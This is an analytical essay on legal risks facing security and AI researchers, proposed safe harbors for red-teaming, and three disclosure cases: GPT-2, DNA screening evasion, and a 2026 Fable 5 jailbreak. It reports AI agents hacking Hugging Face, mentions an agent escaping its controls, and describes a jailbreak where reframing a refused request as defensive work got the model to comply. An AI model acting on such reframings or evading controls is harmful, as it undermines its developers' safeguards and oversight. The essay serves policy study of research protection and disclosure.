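*Sticking their heads out above the parapets* (Park and Thomas, 2026) gives the fullest account of how legal risk changes researchers' behaviour. Park and Thomas interviewed 36 researchers in the United States and Britain who had experienced legal risk. These researchers described 130 projects and incidents spanning three decades. Park and Thomas also spoke to eight professionals who support such researchers.

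Some researchers had abandoned projects or withdrawn talks. Others had kept looking for flaws but stopped reporting them. In *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research*, Pisaniello, Park and Thomas (2026) call this stockpiling and warn that a private collection of flaws makes its owner a target for hacking, bribery and coercion. One researcher from a poor neighbourhood said that a stranger had offered a large sum for such a collection. The researcher was tempted but did not sell.

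In the worked example, a researcher who said nothing did far more harm than one who reported privately, even though the example assumed that her copy of the finding stayed secret. If criminals can buy or steal that copy, saying nothing does even more harm.

*Above the Parapets* (2026), a post by the campaign group Disclose.io, concludes that stockpiling is happening "at scale". The interviews can't show that, because Park and Thomas chose people for having run into legal risk. But the 2017 survey found the same behaviour: one respondent had kept a flaw secret for a decade, and another had destroyed his or her notes. Several had released their findings anonymously.

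Some researchers withhold findings for reasons other than fear of the law. In an earlier set of interviews, covered by Help Net Security's *How security researchers deal with risks stemming from their activities*, researchers also held back to protect third parties or their own reputations. A safe harbor shouldn't change the desire to protect third parties, and one that worked well would leave that restraint in place.

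### Money, access and skill

The survey of researchers who study X is the best evidence that something other than fear, in this case the loss of free data access, can stop research. In February 2023, the company announced that it would end free access for academics. The new plans cost from $100 to $42,000 a month, and the cheaper ones supplied less data than researchers had previously received for free. By September, the 167 respondents had cancelled 30 projects and moved 27 to other platforms, and another 47 had stalled.

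Most respondents said they had cancelled or paused studies because of the change in data access, Dang reported. Many were also worried about being sued, because in July X had sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that had published critical reports about it. But a promise not to sue would not have helped a team that could not afford the data. One of the lost projects was Botometer, a tool for detecting automated accounts that Elon Musk, X's owner, had himself cited, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *What happened to academic research on Twitter?* (2023).

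In the 2017 survey, by contrast, security researchers cited legal concerns more strongly than lack of data, computing power or time. The difference makes sense because people who study a platform need data that only the platform can supply in bulk. A security researcher who has bought a product can examine it without the maker's help, so the maker's main way to stop her is to threaten her.

Anyone with an ordinary account can try to jailbreak a chatbot, and the subscription costs little, so the fear of losing the account or being sued could well be the main obstacle to that work. Other studies need many thousands of queries, a version of the model that stays the same for months, or access to its internal workings. Longpre and colleagues say that developers rarely provide internal access to closed models. A safe harbor wouldn't provide it either.

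The surveys of security researchers did not list lack of skill as a possible reason, so they can't rule it out. Someone without the skill to find a flaw would gain nothing from legal protection. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* reports that many academics do not consider legal risk, or assume that their university's ethics board has dealt with it. A safe harbor would protect these academics from unexpected legal trouble, but they would do the research without it.

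### Restrictions and dismissals in 2026

A developer can also hinder research without threatening anyone. Anthropic imposed limits on AI research uses of Fable 5 without disclosing them, then withdrew them in June 2026 after protests. An undisclosed limit can't deter researchers, but it may spoil their results if they mistake its effects for the model's normal behaviour. The technical safe harbor mainly concerns account penalties, so it might not prevent such a limit.

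At the start of October, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three members of its safety team, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reported that OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, an outside organisation that investigated how the company's AI agents had hacked Hugging Face in July.

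Korbak gave a different account, which The Indian Express quoted in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He wrote that OpenAI's only stated objection was to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. He believed he was fired for repeatedly warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026), the three also denied being the source of a press article about security concerns over OpenAI's latest model.

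OpenAI replied on October 9 that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the three researchers had described. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. The full statement, published in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, does not specify what information the researchers allegedly mishandled, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

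OpenAI may have had good grounds for the dismissals. A company has to keep some information confidential, including flaws it has not yet fixed. But the dismissals could deter other employees if they don't know which disclosures are prohibited, because they would then be safest saying less to outsiders than the company allows. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reported that the three told OpenAI's safety committees they feared this had already begun. They are not neutral, and nobody has yet measured the effect.

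The proposed safe harbors would not have covered these insiders, because they protect only outsiders. Outside investigators depend on people inside a company to tell them what to look for, so protecting outsiders will achieve less if insiders are afraid to talk to them.

### The law

American researchers have more protection from prosecutors than from companies. The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 2021, and in 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring charges over good-faith security research. But a future administration could withdraw that policy. Researchers told Park and Thomas they were unsure whether such improvements would last.

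Copyright law bans circumventing technical locks, with a temporary exemption for security research. Supporters asked for a similar exemption for research on generative AI. The Copyright Office recommended against it in October 2024, largely because it thought the obstacles researchers described came from companies' control of their own platforms rather than from the ban. These exemptions come up for review every three years, so the next decision is due in 2027. Even if supporters win an exemption then, a developer could still close a researcher's account.

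The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, deals with that problem for some people. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to give independent evaluators access to their models, and not to retaliate against them by legal or technical means for testing a model or publishing the results. The evaluators must meet conditions similar to those in the 2024 proposal. A developer can't normally delay publication for more than 30 business days, much less than the 90 days usual in computer security. The promise helps evaluators the developer has accepted, so an unaffiliated person with an ordinary account may get little from it.

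Belgium, Malta, the Netherlands and Portugal have passed laws that protect security research within set limits, according to *Accepted Practices for Good-Faith Security Research*. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act urges other member states to reduce researchers' exposure to criminal liability, but leaves the matter to national law. Britain promised in late 2025 to revise its Computer Misuse Act.

Researchers can be punished where such protection is missing. *Research Threats*, a list of legal actions against researchers, includes the case of a programmer who found a flaw while analysing software for a customer. The vendor denied the flaw, and a court fined the programmer 3,000 euros for unauthorised access.

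### What a promise not to sue would cover

The interviews suggest that a developer's promise not to sue would address much of what researchers fear. Park and Thomas's participants named contract law far more often than any other source of risk, because companies' terms of service forbid so much of the work researchers need to do. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act came next, followed by the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The legal safe harbor would cover a developer's own claims under all three without any change in the law.

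Defamation came fourth, and it matters because a company may object more to what the researcher writes than to the test itself. X accused the Center for Countering Digital Hate of improperly accessing data and of making false claims about X's moderation. A safe harbor that covers only access would leave a company free to sue over the findings, so it should explicitly cover publication too.

About a quarter of respondents in the 2017 survey said fear of legal action had led them to change or drop a project. This is a rough upper limit on the share of such researchers whose decisions a safe harbor could have changed, because some would still have feared prosecutors or companies that had not offered one. The figure leaves out people who had already given up research or never started, and a safe harbor might matter more for them.

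A lawyer may give a researcher some of the same benefits as a safe harbor. One lawyer told Park and Thomas that a vendor will often drop a threat as soon as the researcher's counsel appears. This helps after a threat arrives, whereas a safe harbor also reassures people who would otherwise never have risked doing the research. University lawyers were less reliable, since their job is to protect the university. A fund for independent lawyers would be a useful addition to a safe harbor, especially for people without an employer to defend them.

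### Bounties and unanswered reports

Bug bounty hunters already work under something like a safe harbor, and they do not seem very worried about legal threats. In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (2023), hunters ranked legal threats second from last among their challenges. Few mentioned safe harbors when asked to list the benefits of bounties, but they rated safe harbors fairly important when asked about them directly. Eight interviewees recalled legal action against hunters.

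The protection may have removed the fear, but people who fear lawsuits are also less likely to become bug hunters. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to question the same people before and after a company offered protection.

Bounties can also silence researchers if the terms forbid publication. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Legal Restrictions on Vulnerability Disclosure*, argued that coordinated disclosure remains a good idea only as long as full disclosure is a threat. A company that pays for a report and can then suppress it forever no longer faces that threat. Bounty terms should therefore let AI developers delay publication but not prevent it.

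Researchers seem to care more about hearing back from a vendor than about being paid. In the 2016 survey, 15% expected a payment for reporting a flaw, while 70% expected the vendor to keep in touch with them. More than a quarter had published a flaw because a vendor missed a deadline, and another 20% had considered it. If AI researchers are similar, a developer could prevent some premature publication by replying to reports.

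*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws, reporting programmes that accept more than security flaws, and a central body to pass each report to every developer affected. The central body would be especially useful for jailbreaks that work on several companies' models. The standard form and broader programmes would be worth having even if researchers didn't fear lawsuits.

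### Whether selected testers are enough

Developers could argue that they don't need a general safe harbor because they already invite experts to test their models. Those arrangements have produced important results. The UK AI Security Institute found jailbreaks in every system it tested. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI gave the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research six days' access to its offices to investigate. An outsider with an ordinary account could not have done that investigation, even with legal protection.

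The weakness of selective access is that the company decides who gets it. Longpre and colleagues report that some access programmes do not tell applicants when they are rejected, and that researchers believe knowing people at the company helps them get access. The permission requests of 2017 are better evidence, although they concern other products. When companies could choose whom to permit, they mostly chose professors, and some wanted control over what the professors published.

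Selective access and a safe harbor are also suited to finding different flaws. A few experts with deep access are more likely to find a universal jailbreak or discover how an agent escaped its controls, while the large and varied crowd that a safe harbor protects is more likely to notice that a safeguard fails in a particular language or that an image generator copies a particular artist. A developer that offered only selective access would miss many of the flaws a crowd would notice until its customers found them.

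### Measuring the effect

HackerOne's standard safe harbor for AI research, issued in January 2026, could provide the before-and-after data that the surveys lack. Companies that adopt it will do so on different dates, so researchers could compare each company's reports before and after adoption with those of companies that had not yet adopted it. Without that comparison, they could mistake a rise in reports caused by a new model for an effect of the safe harbor, since people rush to test new models regardless of the rules.

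The safe harbor's effect on reporting may be large enough to detect. Suppose a company receives 20 valid reports a month, and the safe harbor raises this to 26. It would receive 120 reports in the six months before the change and 156 in the six months after, a bigger increase than chance would usually produce. The total alone would not be enough to judge the safe harbor, so the company should also record how many reports described flaws it didn't know about and how many came from people who had never reported before. If nearly all the additional reports came from established researchers, the safe harbor would be doing little for people who had been afraid to take part.

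The same records should cover misuse. A developer that runs a technical safe harbor could count the protected accounts that turned out to be stolen or run by impostors, and record what those users obtained before it closed the accounts. Comparing that count with the number of genuine researchers it would have suspended under its old rules would directly test Longpre and colleagues' registration scheme.

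## Three disclosure decisions and their consequences

Few developers publish records like these, so researchers have to work out the consequences of disclosure decisions from individual cases. In 2019 OpenAI held back a text generator because it feared misuse. From 2023 a team led by Microsoft researchers kept quiet about a weakness in DNA screening software while its makers worked on a fix. In June 2026 Amazon told Anthropic and then the US government about a jailbreak of Fable 5, and within days nobody could use the model. None of the three cases involved a confirmed attack, but the decisions had very different consequences.

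### GPT-2 and the fear of fake text

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019. The model had learned from about 8 million web pages and could continue almost any opening with a page of fairly fluent prose. OpenAI published a paper on how the model worked and released a small version with 124 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, along with the training data and code. It feared people would use the full model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online and produce spam and abuse in bulk.

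GPT-2 had no safeguards to defeat, so OpenAI was withholding a new ability rather than a safety finding. But OpenAI faced much the same choice as someone who has found a jailbreak, and it chose a form of graded disclosure. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Meanwhile, it arranged for four outside research organisations to study the larger versions.

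Critics borrowed the argument from software security that secrecy rarely stops a determined attacker and mostly keeps information from people who would build defences. OpenAI's supporters compared the delay to the weeks a researcher gives a vendor before publishing a flaw. Neither comparison fitted well. A vendor's delay ends when the patch is ready, but no patch could make readers less willing to believe a fluent article, so no particular event would make the full release safe. The critics overlooked that programmers can repair flaws in published source code, whereas people who downloaded GPT-2 would have the tool itself and could do nothing to make other people's copies safer.

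The secrecy lasted about six months. On August 22, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, released their own model of the same size. They had used about $50,000 worth of donated cloud computing and adapted the public code of the fake-news generator Grover. They argued that others could do the same and that defenders needed large models to recognise machine-written text. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had announced a replica in June but decided not to release it after talking to OpenAI and others. His restraint made no lasting difference once Gokaslan and Cohen released theirs, as one would predict from Bostrom and colleagues' model of the unilateralist's curse.

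OpenAI had made replication much easier by publishing its method in February. Withholding the weights delayed only people who lacked the money or skill to train a model themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe expected weights to help those people most, so the delay had some value, but it was bound to be short.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI learned in the meantime. OpenAI monitored public forums and found people discussing how they might misuse GPT-2, but no direct evidence that any of them had done so. Most of them seemed to understand little about machine learning. OpenAI thought press coverage of its announcement had prompted much of this discussion, which had died down by May. In a survey by Cornell researchers, people rated the full model's articles 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72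 for those from the version OpenAI had released in August. By that measure, releasing the full model added little to what anyone could already do. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but did not consider this good enough to rely on alone.

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Forums are a limited place to look, because competent propagandists have no reason to discuss their work there and their posts aren't labelled as machine-written. That autumn Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used GPT-2 to write about a thousand comments on a state's proposed changes to its Medicaid programme. He submitted them to a government website and then told officials which ones to discard. Volunteers could not reliably tell his comments from comments written by people. Someone with worse motives could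 have done the same without OpenAI noticing.

If OpenAI had released the full GPT-2 model in February 2019, there would probably not have been a wave of convincing fake news that summer, because cheap human writers and simpler software already met most spammers' needs. The fear of misuse was reasonable but early. In May 2024, OpenAI reported that five covert influence operations had used its later models, and even those operations did not appear to have gained much of an audience. The staged release gave researchers some time to study detection and persuasion, but most outside researchers had to wait for the full model.

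### DNA screening and vetted data

Many companies that make synthetic DNA for laboratories use screening software to check whether an order resembles the genes for known toxins or parts of dangerous viruses. In late 2023, Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft began to study whether AI tools for designing proteins could weaken this check. They found that the tools could redesign harmful proteins so that some screening software failed to recognise them.

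The team treated the problem like a newly discovered software flaw and privately told the US government, the synthesis industry and makers of screening software. Several people who could repair the software joined the study, so defenders received the details they needed without a public announcement. The team posted a first account in December 2024, about a year after the work began. The full paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* by Wittmann and colleagues, appeared in *Science* in October 2025.

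The team tested four screening programs on more than 70,000 redesigned versions of 72 harmful proteins. After the updates, the programs detected on average about 97% of the versions that computer models predicted were most likely to work. The researchers never made the proteins, so the share of working proteins that would still get through could be higher or lower than 3%. Protein design tools also keep improving, and co-author Adam Clore of the DNA company IDT described the repair as incomplete and called for more testing. An updated program helps only if companies use it, and in 2025 some synthesis companies still did not screen their orders at all.

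The published paper explains the problem and reports the overall results. The sensitive data and code are available only through the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit. IBBIS checks who is asking and why, and approved users sign an agreement, with stricter conditions for more hazardous material. Microsoft gave money to keep the service running. IBBIS may release material more widely once it is no longer dangerous. This addresses a common weakness of restricted archives, whose keepers often have no reason to revisit a decision.

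Vetting made it harder for outsiders to check the work. Someone who doubts the 97% figure has to apply for the data, and several of the authors worked for companies that make or use the screening programs. A well-known laboratory will probably find it easier to show a legitimate purpose than a small one in a country where the reviewers know few people. But the public paper is enough for a reader who only wants to know whether screening has a gap and whether it needs money and attention.

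Publishing everything in 2023 would have revealed a weakness that synthesis companies had not begun to repair. Publishing nothing would probably not have kept the general idea secret for long, since the design tools were public and many biologists could guess that screening by resemblance might fail. Wittmann and colleagues therefore published the general idea but restricted access to the large tested collection, which would have been harder for others to reproduce and would have saved an attacker the most effort.

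The outcome looks good, though nobody knows whether an attacker would have used the weakness in either case. Investigators have no known misuse to compare, and the feared harm is rare enough that several years without an incident would provide little evidence of how likely it is.

### The Fable 5 report reaches Washington

Anthropic released Fable 5 alongside Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model with fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive security work. Only the safeguards kept the public from using abilities that Anthropic considered dangerous, so any way around them was bound to attract attention.

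Amazon's researchers promptly told Anthropic what they had found, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the findings during a call with White House officials that he had scheduled for another purpose. The officials encouraged him to speak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

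At about 1 p.m. on Friday, officials told Anthropic that it had 90 minutes to take both models down. The directive from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, arrived at 5:21 p.m. and barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access without a licence, even those in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

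The suspension ended in stages. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In a letter summarised in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on rules for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to impose the controls again.

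### Conflicting accounts

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that a trusted partner had found the jailbreak and that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei called the risk minor and refused, so the government reluctantly imposed the controls. Anonymous officials quoted in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) said Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. A person close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to resolve the matter, and the company said the government had explicitly approved the release.

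The accounts may conflict less than they appear to. Anthropic could have argued that the finding did not justify withdrawing the model, and officials could have heard this as a refusal to do anything. Ninety minutes left very little time to test a fix or clear up a misunderstanding.

The directive didn't help, because Lutnick's letter gave no reason why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic said that evening that it had received only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak and believed the action was a misunderstanding. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process based on technical evidence.

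Officials may also have had reasons unrelated to Amazon's finding. A person familiar with the matter told Albergotti (2026, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*) that the government suspected a group linked to China had obtained access to Mythos. It was unclear who the group was or how officials knew. Anthropic said the White House had not raised the subject in their conversations about the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

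A month later, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, gave a congressional committee a different account of the decision: "It wasn't based on a phone call." According to S&P Global (2026), he said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, but that no other department had reviewed it because the law did not require that for this kind of letter. Asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that researchers at the same centre tested the safeguards from before and after the suspension and found both extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true, since very strong safeguards might still be too weak for a very capable model, but the government has not published an evaluation that would let anyone check.

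Amazon said the least. Its spokesperson said that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that it was unclear whether Amazon had tested the model at the government's request or on its own initiative. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate the flaw. It isn't clear whether Jassy expected his remarks to lead to a ban.

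### What outside experts could judge

Anthropic gave the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws. She published her assessment in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers had tested Fable 5 on code with publicly known flaws and code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to examine the code when they asked directly, but did related work when they presented it as an ordinary defensive task. People then had to do several more steps by hand. Moussouris did not consider this a bypass, because defenders need a model to do this kind of work.

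Attackers can make the same request, so calling it defensive doesn't settle how dangerous the answer is. Moussouris argued more convincingly that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model less useful for defence, because defenders have to find a flaw before they can repair it.

Anthropic chose Moussouris as the reviewer, which is a reason for some caution, although she told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). A person familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that it saw her as a "radical Democrat", but that has no bearing on whether she described the report correctly. She also sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the directive.

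Nearly 150 security leaders signed the open letter that Stamos organised, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. They asked the government to lift the controls, mainly because the ban took a useful tool away from people who repair software. The letter is good evidence of what defenders thought they would lose, but weaker evidence about the jailbreak, because Moussouris wrote that her colleagues who signed had not yet read the Amazon report.

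Anthropic later ran the most informative test, giving the same code to other models. Several less capable models, including an open-weight one, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one demonstration of an exploit. If the results are right, the finding's marginal risk was close to zero. Anthropic had a strong interest in that result, but other companies' models are available to anyone, so an outsider with the report could repeat most of the test in a day or two.

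Very few outsiders had the report because Amazon and Anthropic kept the details private, as coordinated disclosure normally requires. The public therefore argued about the ban without knowing what the researchers had found. A short public summary of what kind of task the model had performed, and whether older models could do it, would have given attackers almost no help. It might have exposed a mistake within days, or shown critics that the officials had a point.

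### What the suspension cost

The public lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days, and the selected partners that used Mythos 5 for defensive security work lost access for at least two weeks. The loss to defenders may have been considerable. Mozilla had used an earlier version of Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities, which it then fixed in one Firefox release, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model*. The same article quotes Peter Swire, the legal scholar who analysed when disclosure helps security. He thought officials had used export controls to block the models for Americans as well, and warned that weaker defences at foreign banks would also endanger the United States.

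Some drawbacks remained after the models came back. Anthropic's new classifier sends more harmless programming requests to an older model. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the returned model scored 54.8% on the company's coding test, about 10 points lower than in June, though it still came first. The stricter classifier could explain the drop, but this is one vendor's own test. Moussouris argued in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that the classifier hurts organisations that will never qualify for Mythos and have to use whatever is publicly available.

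The controls also affected companies that had nothing to do with the report. In an August 3 letter to the administration, five senators wrote that customers might avoid American models if officials could withdraw them without notice (Senator Gillibrand's office, 2026). They noted that the share price of one Chinese AI laboratory roughly doubled after the suspension, though other news may have moved the price. French and British politicians concluded that their countries should depend less on American models.

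Future reporting may also decline, though nobody has measured this. A researcher with a minor finding may hesitate to report it if officials might respond by taking the product away from everyone. Developers may become less willing to discuss weaknesses with the government, as Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned Nolan within days of the directive.

If Amazon had told only Anthropic, Anthropic would probably have treated the finding as minor and kept Fable 5 on sale, perhaps with a small change to the classifier. On Anthropic's evidence, attackers would have gained almost nothing during those 18 days that other models did not already offer. But worries about China and pressure from the National Security Agency might have led to a suspension anyway. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the controls by pausing access or moving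 at once to fix the flaw. The interruption would then have been shorter, and Anthropic would have chosen it.

### Overreaction or precaution

Officials had some grounds for caution on June 12, though the government is easy to criticize in hindsight. The most capable hacking model on the market had been public for three days, and someone had already got past its safeguards. A small bypass might have led to a larger one, as the UK AI Security Institute's own jailbreak of Fable 5 did.

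Suppose that suspending a model does 10 units of harm, and that leaving it online would do 100 if the jailbreak turned out to be severe. An official should then suspend the model if the chance of a severe jailbreak is more than 10%. Suspension is the right decision at a 20% chance and an overreaction at 2%, but the jailbreak will turn out to be minor 80% of the time in the first case and 98% in the second. Whether the decision was good or bad, the public would usually see officials withdraw the model, no attack follow, and testers conclude that the flaw was small.

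To tell the two apart, outsiders need to know what officials believed at the time and what evidence they had. In a June 18 letter, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, requested the technical evaluations behind the decision and asked whether unrestricted models had the same ability (Representative Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The senators later asked how officials would distinguish isolated jailbreaks and repairable flaws from abilities that create an unacceptable risk. It would have been more useful to have objective standards across the government before imposing the restrictions, which Kessler described to Congress as a step towards such standards (Swift, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*, 2026).

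With an agreed severity scale, such as the one Anthropic drafted afterwards, both sides would have had to write down how far the jailbreak went beyond existing tools. Officials could still have disagreed with the company's assessment, or argued that rating one jailbreak doesn't account for the chance that a worse one will follow. But they would have had to state their reason, and an independent tester could have examined it.

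### Comparing the cases

| | GPT-2 | DNA screening | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Could anyone fix the weakness?** | No, only build detectors | Partly, by updating several companies' software | One company blocked the technique but also some harmless work |
| **Who had the details before wider release?** | OpenAI and its research partners | The study's team, screening companies and officials | Amazon, Anthropic, US officials and at least one outside expert |
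| **Could the decision-makers reverse course?** | They could end the delay but not recall a released model | They could open the restricted data later but not recall a leak | They could restore access but not the lost time and trust |

The DNA case fits the theory of disclosure best. Several companies needed the details and could act on them, so warning them privately provided real protection. With GPT-2, sharing the model with more partners would not have brought OpenAI closer to a fix. Delaying the release was useful mainly for research into how people might misuse the model and how to detect its text.

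Anthropic could change Fable 5 for every customer at once, which is normally the best situation for a private report. It trained the new classifier in about two weeks. Even a fix this quick may not be worth making, since the classifier blocked a technique of little use to attackers and got in the way of honest programmers.

In the Fable case, the number of recipients mattered less than the power of one of them, the government, to order the product off the market. Because of that power, the report could do harm even if nobody leaked the Amazon method. A disclosure policy should therefore specify when officials receive a finding, who checks its severity, and what the developer may submit in reply. Emergency powers could still allow a suspension within hours, but it should lapse after a week or so unless officials justify it to an independent reviewer.

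Publication is hard to reverse, which favours caution, as it did in the worked example. OpenAI could lengthen its delay at any stage, but it could not recall the model after releasing it in November. A suspension is easier to undo, which makes a short one easier to defend. Suspensions still have drawbacks, and officials who regard them as harmless because they are temporary will use them too readily.

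### What three cases cannot settle

These cases became well known because something unusual happened in each. Reports of problems that a developer simply fixes or ignores leave no such record, so nobody can use three famous examples to estimate how often private disclosure works or how often governments overreact. Judging the effects of each decision is also a matter of interpretation, because nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had released GPT-2 differently or if Jassy had not mentioned the finding in his June 2026 call.

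The absence of a known attack is also weak evidence. GPT-2 could do little harm by today's standards, investigators would struggle to trace misuse of the DNA weakness, and Fable 5 was offline for most of the period in question. None of these cases shows what happens when a researcher publishes a complete method that still works against a leading model and gives attackers something they can't get elsewhere.

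They also provide little evidence about the people a safe harbor is meant to protect. The researchers at OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon worked for companies with lawyers, and Amazon's chief executive could speak to the Treasury secretary on the same day he asked. An unaffiliated researcher who found the same flaw in Fable 5 would have had nobody to call in Washington and only an ordinary account, which Anthropic could close.
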